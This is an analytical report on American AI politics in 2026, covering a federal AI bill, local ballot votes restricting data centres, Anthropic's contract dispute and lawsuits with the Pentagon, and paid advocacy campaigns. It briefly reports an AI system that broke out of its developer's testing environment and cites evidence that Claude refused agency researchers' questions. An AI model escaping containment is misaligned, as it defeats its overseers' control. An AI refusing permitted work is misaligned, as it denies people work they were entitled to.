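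Voters did give her that freedom, but few can have had preemption in mind. Some politicians still read the result as an instruction on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, said the new Congress faced "mounting pressure" and cited NBC's exit poll figure of 56% for AI and data centres. That figure is probably too high, but a politician who believes it, or fears that an opponent will use it, may act on it.

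Safety incidents also strengthened the case for tougher rules. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Such incidents could explain the new reporting and audit requirements even if public opinion had not changed. They explain floor preemption less well, because Trahan had not proposed it in July, when she and her co-sponsors already knew of the breakout.

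Floor preemption would give the public more protection but could make the bill harder to pass. The industry wants one set of rules, but under a floor any state could still add its own. Courts or regulators would have to decide which laws counted as "more protective". A state might require faster incident reports than federal law does, but for fewer kinds of incident. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A version without Obernolte would appeal even less to the Republican senators whose votes it needs.

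By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but at the start of December it had not become law, and Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. Unless the outgoing Congress passes it in its last weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Butler said he didn't expect a president to sign an AI bill within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

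States are still working on AI laws. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further AI safety laws to close what it called a federal oversight "gap". In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session, and legislators are considering whether to require independent audits.

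## Ballot measures on data centres and on children's use of AI

On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) puts the average margin at 49 percentage points. Strongly Republican Edgewater in Florida and solidly Democratic Alhambra in California both voted for bans. These results show what people want more clearly than congressional races do, because ballot questions carry no party labels, while a vote against data centres in a congressional race was usually also a vote for a Democrat.

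In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five measures for the whole year, and by mid-August Ballotpedia News (2026) had counted eight.

### Counting the measures

Published totals differ partly because they cover different periods. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers the year up to 13 November and counts 46 results for limits and one against. Six of the 47 were probably decided before Election Day, since *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives that number for earlier votes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) mentions thirteen states, compared with Common Dreams' ten. The higher figure may include Michigan and New Hampshire, which voted earlier, and Arkansas, which voted in December.

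Counts for 3 November alone also vary. Redbud Consulting's own tracker listed 44 measures before the vote and at least 45 afterwards. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) repeats a figure of 47 from the Ohio Capital Journal. Anyone compiling a count has to decide whether a general zoning measure is about data centres, which could explain differences of this size. None of the counts shows more than one win for developers that day.

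Ohio's 21 measures came from 18 communities, because Wilmington voted separately on rezoning four parcels of land. Headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerate what voters approved. Eleven of the 21 Ohio measures ban data centres altogether or above a certain size, according to the list in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Grove City's measure only requires a citywide vote on large projects, and Monroeville's was a non-binding question. Several towns in Maine approved temporary pauses.

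In more than half of the Ohio measures, at least about 77% of voters took the restrictive side. FOX 2 Detroit reported that 57% of adults in Ohio Northern University's statewide poll supported legal restrictions and caps on large data centres' power use. The difference is probably because towns mostly vote on data centres when a developer wants to build nearby or opponents have organised. A score of 40 to 1 therefore overstates how hostile the whole country is to data centres.

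Opponents in some other places never got a vote. Ballotpedia recorded that campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, also in Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a developer's tax incentives.

### Piqua, Edgewater and Ottawa

In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, Meta plans a $1 billion data centre that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. City commissioners approved the project in November 2025 through an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings (WYSO, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*, 2026). Residents then petitioned to recall three of the five commissioners, including Mayor James Vetter, who called the data centre "the best economic development Piqua has seen in 40 years". One voter told WVXU that the city had handled the project "sneakily" (*Piqua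 voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*, 2026).

Piqua held the recall on the same day as the general election but on a separate ballot. Voters decided whether to remove each commissioner and who should replace him, according to WYSO's *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (2026). At least 70% voted to remove each of the three. WHIO-TV's *Voters approve recall of 3 Piqua city commissioners* (2026) reported turnout of only 35.88%, so people with strong feelings may have been over-represented. But on the general election ballot, 67% also approved a city charter amendment banning data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts.

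The commissioners later unanimously chose Paul Simmons, who had voted against Meta's project, as mayor (WHIO-TV's *New Piqua commissioners, mayor sworn in after recent recalls* (2026)). It is still uncertain whether the ban applies to Meta, and the city said in a statement that it was reviewing the wording (WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026)). In February 2027, residents will vote on a second amendment to the same part of the charter.

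In Edgewater, politicians led the campaign for a ban. The city council unanimously banned AI data centres on 14 September, and in November voters added the ban to the city charter. The mayor, Diezel DePew, had pointed out that five council members could undo an ordinary ban, but only voters could change the charter (FOX 35 Orlando's *Edgewater approves ban on AI data centers as Orange County weighs moratorium* (2026)). No company had proposed a data centre in Edgewater or anywhere else in its county (WFTV's *Edgewater residents to vote on potential AI data center bans this November* (2026)), so the ban cost the city no known investment.

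Voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with 71.85% in favour. According to O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, residents collected enough signatures for a ballot measure, but the city commission took no action on their proposal. Two residents sued, and in October a judge ruled that voters would decide.

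The commission had meanwhile ended its contract with the developer, Lightfield Energy, which had not submitted the agreements the city required. The petition may have encouraged the commission to do so, but the missing agreements were reason enough. But the vote took the decision away from future commissions, since only voters can change the ban during its ten-year term. KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026) reported that at least three other Kansas cities sued residents over their petitions.

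Piqua and Ottawa fit Schattschneider's account well, because residents who had failed to persuade their officials took the dispute to everyone else.

### Two towns that sided with developers

Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, was the exception on 3 November. It voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city could approve large projects. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Harwood's mayor, who opposed the measure, denied that the result was a simple referendum on data centres.

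Tax revenue was a large part of the argument. Chris Higgins, a Harwood councilman, told The Straits Times (*Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, 2026) that the measure could have led Applied Digital to try to remove its site from the town's boundaries, putting the town's tax revenue at risk. Michael Swartz, who organised the petition, paid for his campaign himself, while the mayor and the local chamber of commerce urged people to vote no. Swartz complained about how the town had worded the question.

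Developers won again on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, where residents had challenged two council ordinances that authorised bonds of up to $50 billion and $5 billion for a data centre. Voters approved the combined $55 billion, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026), so both ordinances seem to have survived. The vote was on financing for a data centre already under construction.

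People may accept a data centre more readily when it will be built anyway and they are mainly deciding who gets the tax revenue. But in Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a 25-megawatt cap after site work had begun on one project. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote for 8 December on a 180-day pause. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on banning data centres of 25 megawatts or more, which would threaten a $3.4 billion project described in Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

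### A vote on electricity bills or on AI

WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, found that the Ohio votes were closely tied to the cost of living. People in several communities told her they were already making hard choices about money and feared higher electricity bills. Others worried about noise, pollution, water use and official secrecy. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) also reports concern about the loss of farmland and the private gas plants that some developers build to power their sites.

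Some activists object to AI itself because of its effects on jobs and mental health and the possibility that it could kill everyone. Angela Huffman, president of the farming group Farm Action, helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, but said she did not oppose AI in general. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, suggested spreading 25-megawatt data centres among several towns.

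The measures are mostly about land and electricity. Piqua's covers buildings used mainly for "digital information services", so it would treat a large data centre for video streaming the same as one for AI, and it would let an AI company build a small data centre. None of the 21 Ohio measures, as WVXU summarises them, sets conditions on how a company trains or tests its models. A vote for one is therefore weak evidence of whether the voter wants safety audits or opposes preemption.

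These votes can still give the public leverage over AI companies, whatever the voters' reasons, because frontier developers need data centres. But residents were voting only on the data centre itself, so they could block it or make approval harder, but could not agree to it in return for safer AI.

### What companies spent and offered

In Trenton, developers campaigned hard against an organised local group. Prologis, which was building a 250-megawatt data centre in the city, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce helped fund a group called Trenton Community Alliance, which canvassed, handed out yard signs and ran ads against the cap. The city also promoted the benefits data centres could bring, including a year without its general-fund property tax, a 30% discount on YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for schools, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026).

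Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can often persuade voters in ballot measures, so a four-to-one defeat suggests that Trenton's opponents held their views firmly. In Harwood, by contrast, local leaders opposed the measure and won. Residents may trust a mayor's warning about lost taxes more than a developer's advertisement.

Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 nationwide. Mother Jones repeats the ratio without giving the sums behind it, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much either side spent. The same article reports $474 million from Elon Musk, but that money went to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, so it should not be counted as spending on these local measures.

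### What the votes stopped

Trenton's cap blocked a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre. Its effect on the Prologis project is less clear because of "vested rights", which can let a developer finish a project under the rules in force before a new restriction. Prologis says the vote does not affect its project. Nick Owens, a co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, disagrees because the company has done only site work. In WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, he says Ohio courts have not settled when a project of this size gains vested rights. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead.

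A city that refuses a data centre may also be sued for damages. Thor Equities, a property company, sued Urbana, Ohio, over a moratorium and zoning changes that had blocked its project. The company offered the city $50 million to settle and allow the project. WYSO reported that Urbana could owe more than $100 million in damages if it continues to fight the case. The city's voters nevertheless banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts and recalled their mayor.

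A state government can stop much more construction than a town can. On 21 September, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits, Stanciuc reported. Texas held none of the 41 local votes, so the pressure on Abbott probably came mainly from his re-election race. The halt is better evidence of public influence than a campaign speech, because it withheld permits that developers needed. A long moratorium could also hurt Anthropic, which supports stricter AI rules, because a 6,400-megawatt site already under construction in Texas is meant mostly for the company.

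Public pressure also reached other states. New York stopped development of data centres above 50 megawatts for a year. Maine's legislature passed a pause in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Voters in eight Maine towns then approved their own restrictions, and the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a statewide pause.

Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. Companies may still build much of that capacity, because some projects will have vested rights and some restrictions may be mild. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, promised only a "conditional" moratorium, which a Conserve Ohio organiser dismissed as "political doublespeak".

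Conserve Ohio wants voters to amend the state constitution in 2027 to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. It had collected roughly 150,000 signatures by mid-November. The number it needs depends on how many people voted for governor. Because turnout on 3 November was high, the requirement will probably rise from about 413,000 to more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

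Companies responded to the backlash with promises. On 5 November, two days after the election, OpenAI pledged to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centres and to introduce environmental protection plans. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, announced a voluntary pledge to be more open and avoid straining local power and water supplies. An analyst at the Kansas Health Institute told KCUR that public anger had already led Microsoft to stop asking elected officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

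The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the election, though the pledge also served its interest in getting future sites approved. Paying for power addresses concerns about electricity costs, which are the easiest objection to settle with money. It does little for people who object to AI itself or to the loss of farmland. A voluntary promise is also hard to enforce unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

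### Whether companies simply build elsewhere

Ohio has more than 200 data-centre projects planned or under construction, and only 18 of its communities voted in November. A developer that wants 1,000 megawatts can't build under a 25-megawatt cap, but it can look for another town that wants the tax revenue, perhaps nearby. The land for Amazon's project lies outside Trenton, so the city's cap prevents the annexation, but the township or county could still allow a data centre there.

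Local votes therefore give people more influence over where and on what terms companies build than over how much. If towns compete for tax revenue, a company can use one town's offer to seek better terms from another. This becomes harder as the area that restricts construction grows. A company can easily leave Ottawa, but if it left Texas it would give up the state with the most planned data centres.

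Even moving to a willing town takes time, and delay can hurt a developer racing its rivals. But companies that already have permits may benefit. National Law Review notes that existing data centres face less new competition when others can't get approval, and their owners may be able to charge higher rents. Some owners therefore have less reason than others to fight the restrictions.

### Threatening a vote

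A petition can bring results before anyone votes. In Mason, Michigan, residents who considered the city's ordinance regulating data centres too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum on it. The city council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote. The mayor explained that waiting for a vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months, whereas the council could pass a new version at its next meeting. The repeal left the council in control of what the new version would say.

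Both sides of a dispute over children's use of AI in California filed statewide ballot initiatives. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed one in October 2025 to restrict AI chatbots for children, shortly after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill the group had supported. OpenAI filed a rival initiative in December. On 9 January 2026, the two announced that they had combined their proposals as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which called for companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent safety audits.

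Each side had reason to avoid a contest. OpenAI would have been campaigning against a children's group when voters were likely to favour protecting children. Common Sense would have faced a much richer opponent, and voters confused by two similar measures might have rejected both. The threat of a vote therefore probably gave both sides leverage, even if they also agreed on much of the substance. Voters' likely support strengthened Common Sense's position, but the two organisations settled the terms between themselves.

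## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out over how the military could use AI. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department blacklisted the company. Americans don't vote on military contracts, so most people could take part in the dispute only as customers or employees of AI companies. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and changed the wording within days, after a public backlash.

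### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out the two disputed uses. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see or block the military's requests to Claude. Despite these limits, the department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

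That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, were exchanging draft terms by email.

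Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The department normally reserves the supply-chain risk label, which lets it exclude a supplier, for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He publicly refused on 26 February.

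At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department completed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

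Both sides had stated their views publicly before the ultimatum. Amodei had published an essay in January about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports had quoted Hegseth saying he wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". But Anthropic's public refusal came after it had failed to get its terms in private, which is when Schattschneider would expect the weaker side to seek a larger audience.

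### Who should set the limits

The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not add limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Common Dreams reported. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request". Michael's objection was more practical. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for Anthropic's permission during an operation.

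Anthropic objected to particular uses of Claude, not to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said his company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law could not settle the concern about surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

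These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. A government can set its own military policy and buy from someone else, while a company can decline to sell for uses it thinks unsafe or wrong. A refusal works like a veto only if no other supplier will do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors", which undercuts his public claim that the company was trying to "seize veto power". Rivalry between AI companies reduced Anthropic's leverage. Its refusal could do little to restrict the military because a competitor was ready to take the contract.

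### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. It accepted the looser phrase "all lawful purposes" but said it had other protections. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices that could be part of an autonomous weapon, and that it would run its own safety software to check that the military kept to the limits. Anthropic, by contrast, had held out for a written ban that it had no technical means to enforce. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won a deal with Anthropic's former customer.

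On 2 March, OpenAI added terms that rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from companies, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The restriction on bought data matters because the government may be able to legally buy information that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

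The new wording still had gaps. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* quoted a clause saying that the military shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance, which might not cover information about Americans that it gathers incidentally. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had raised more doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that secrecy would make it hard to understand how military AI affects people in wars, TechRadar reported. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the revision changed anything the military did.

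The backlash probably caused the revision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to the changes after "widespread backlash", although they had not yet formally signed them. Altman himself had approached Michael. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered". Without the backlash, OpenAI might still have found the gap eventually, but it would have had less reason to fix it in two days.

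The department also made a concession, since it had insisted for months that a supplier should impose no limits beyond the law. The concession may have been easy to make, because the new clause begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws" and officials could read it as restating limits they already accepted. They had also just blacklisted one supplier and had reason to keep another.

### Employees and customers

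Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. Employee pressure may work at OpenAI, where Brockman later withdrew a political donation after employees protested. Altman had also sent the revised contract language to his staff before he published it. That may have been a response to employee pressure, but a chief executive would probably explain a controversial contract to employees even if none of them had threatened to leave.

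Some employees of rival companies also supported Anthropic in court. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies argued in a brief that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about AI's risks. Lin cited the brief, but on a point the government had not contested, so the brief is unlikely to have decided the case.

Customers could object by cancelling ChatGPT and switching to Claude or another chatbot. A boycott could have pressed OpenAI to revise the contract, but none of these accounts of the revision shows that it did. Axios described a broad backlash without measuring how much of it came from customers, and OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible". Any effect of consumer pressure can't be separated from that of criticism by employees, journalists and surveillance experts.

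The figures people often cite for boycotts would not settle this on their own. App-store rankings compare how fast people are downloading different apps, so Claude could rise because the dispute was in the news, even if few people had left ChatGPT. Cancellations would be better evidence, particularly if they had jumped before 2 March and OpenAI's managers had discussed them when deciding to change the contract. General polls about AI don't help much either. NBC's March poll overlapped with the dispute, but voters' views on AI's risks and benefits don't show whether they sided with Anthropic or the Pentagon.

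The customer pressure documented in the court record was on Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic also estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". All these figures come from Anthropic, which was trying to prove in court that the government had harmed it, although the government did not rebut the revenue estimate. Businesses that sell to the government have much more to lose by using a blacklisted supplier than ordinary users have to gain by rewarding a company for its principles.

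Investors were less worried. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for any company, when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. However, the broadest measures had been blocked by a court since March, so the successful listing doesn't show that they would have been harmless.

### Two lawsuits, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company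 against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. The court upheld that designation two to one on 25 September.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
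| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Nothing in either ruling suggests that public support for Anthropic influenced it, but the judges did have to consider the company's appeal to the public as part of the case. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. Michael had written in a memo that the risk from Anthropic increased partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the department, which Lin took to mean applying public pressure.

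She also found little evidence of a security threat. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government's lawyers no longer claimed that it could. His email about being "very close" to a deal, sent two days after the memo, also suggested that he didn't consider Anthropic an enemy. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but ruled that it had no authority to stop all its contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

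Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority in Washington concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the designation. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin gave less weight to what appear to be the same incidents, noting that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that Amodei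 had told the department he did not object to the operation.

The difference between the rulings affects whether companies can safely take a dispute with the government to the public. If officials can blacklist a company for criticising them, other companies will be more likely to keep their objections private, and voters may never learn what the government asked for. Lin's ruling protects public criticism. Under the Washington ruling, the department can still exclude a company that has criticised it, as long as the company has also refused a term the department considers necessary. Anthropic argued in its request for a new hearing that this would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The department's side can reasonably reply that a supplier should not be able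 to protect its contracts just by giving interviews.

Many groups that disagreed with Anthropic about regulation supported it in this dispute. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups, including CCIA, which was campaigning against state AI laws. Even OpenAI told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Other companies had an obvious interest in opposing a penalty that the government could later use against them. This shared fear gave Anthropic allies in court, even though the companies' rivalry with Anthropic made it easier for the department to replace Claude.

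### What the government changed

The government kept working with Anthropic when it needed the company's technology. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how they might work together on Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment". What Anthropic's models could do explains these contacts better than public sympathy for the company does.

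The department held its position on the disputed terms. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company's products were "definitely" supply-chain risks and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He said Anthropic's terms prevented the department from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much broader than the two restrictions that Lin's order described and Michael's emails had helped to document. The department's only clear retreat was from the wider bans, under a court order.

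On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The administration urged the court to refuse, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request still seemed undecided at the start of December. Until the court rules, military contractors have to treat the exclusion as active, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's right to compete for work with other federal agencies.

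## Advertising and offers to share the gains from AI

AI companies and their critics also sought public support outside elections. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, paid influencers and recruited supporters online, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety nonprofit, ran ads for stricter rules. The companies also began to talk about sharing their wealth. OpenAI proposed a national fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and Anthropic set aside 5% of its shares for public benefit.

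### Build American AI's supporters and influencers

In February 2026, Build American AI claimed to have 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and hoped for a million by late May. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reports that the advocates were signing petitions and contacting congressional offices but not donating. The group had copied the idea from the cryptocurrency industry, which said it mobilised 52 million people in 2023, or about one American adult in five.

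Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that most of the names seemed to come from online ads, which had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by early March and drawn 10 to 12 million views. If so, each name cost little more than a dollar. The ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Someone could agree with that without wanting Congress to override state AI laws, the group's main goal. But a congressional office that receives hundreds of calls can't easily tell how the callers were recruited.

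WIRED reported that Build American AI was funding influencers' social media posts in favour of American AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays WIRED's finding that the campaign encouraged influencers to describe China's progress as a danger to American jobs, data privacy and national security. FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*, a weak source, puts the reported offer at $5,000 per TikTok video. Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the network behind the campaign, says in its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) that the campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers and that their posts did not disclose the sponsor.

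Left-leaning audiences were a sensible target because Democrats were much more negative about AI than Republicans. These audiences were also the most likely to reject the message if they knew who was paying for it. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so even a viewer who learned that the group had paid for a video could not have found out whose money it was.

In late August the group turned to data centres. It had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions in battleground states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The industry had to pay someone else to defend data centres because few candidates were willing to do so in their own ads.

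### The campaign for stricter rules

FLI began its "Protect What's Human" campaign on 9 February. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that spending could reach up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that the North Carolina ads cost $1.2 million and called for "commonsense safety standards" to protect people's relationships, values and work.

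FLI warns that AI could cause human extinction, but the campaign's slogan is about something more familiar. This may be because the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The institute also polled Americans on policy principles. It found that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI (Future of Life Institute, 2026). These results are a poor guide to how people would vote on a bill, because neither statement mentions a trade-off and few people would want to disagree with either. But broad principles help hold a coalition together. Figures as far apart as the right-wing broadcaster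 Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the institute's declaration.

| Campaign | Budget | Medium | Main message | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, sign-up ads | $500,000 to $600,000 by March 2026 | Online ads | Beat China, keep jobs in America | Transformer |
| Build American AI, influencers | $5,000 per video (reported offer) | TikTok and Instagram | China's AI threatens jobs, privacy and security | IBTimes UK, FOMO Daily, Tech Oversight Project |
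| Build American AI, data centres | Millions of dollars planned | Paid advertising in three states at first | Support for data centres | Axios |
| FLI, Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million | Television, streaming and online | Safety rules to protect relationships, values and work | Hardin, Cardinal & Pine |

The industry warned that China would take jobs if America regulated too much, while FLI warned that AI would take them. The industry said little about children, an issue on which its opponents had already beaten it in Congress.

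Developers also approached the public under their own names. Anthropic invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI. It also started Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at other organisations. According to Fortune (2026), the programme gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. The grants come to at least $4 million, half the maximum budget of FLI's campaign. The programme may win Anthropic goodwill, but it also introduces hundreds of organisations to Claude, so not all of the grant money should be counted as spending on public opinion.

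### Which messages persuade, and for how long

The industry's China argument is unpopular when polls state the tradeoff explicitly. In April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, before Build American AI existed, when it asked 2,299 registered voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

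The industry may still have picked its best argument, since competitiveness was the only subject on which AI came out ahead in Fox's April poll. The industry also doesn't need to persuade a majority if the message is really meant for Republican members of Congress.

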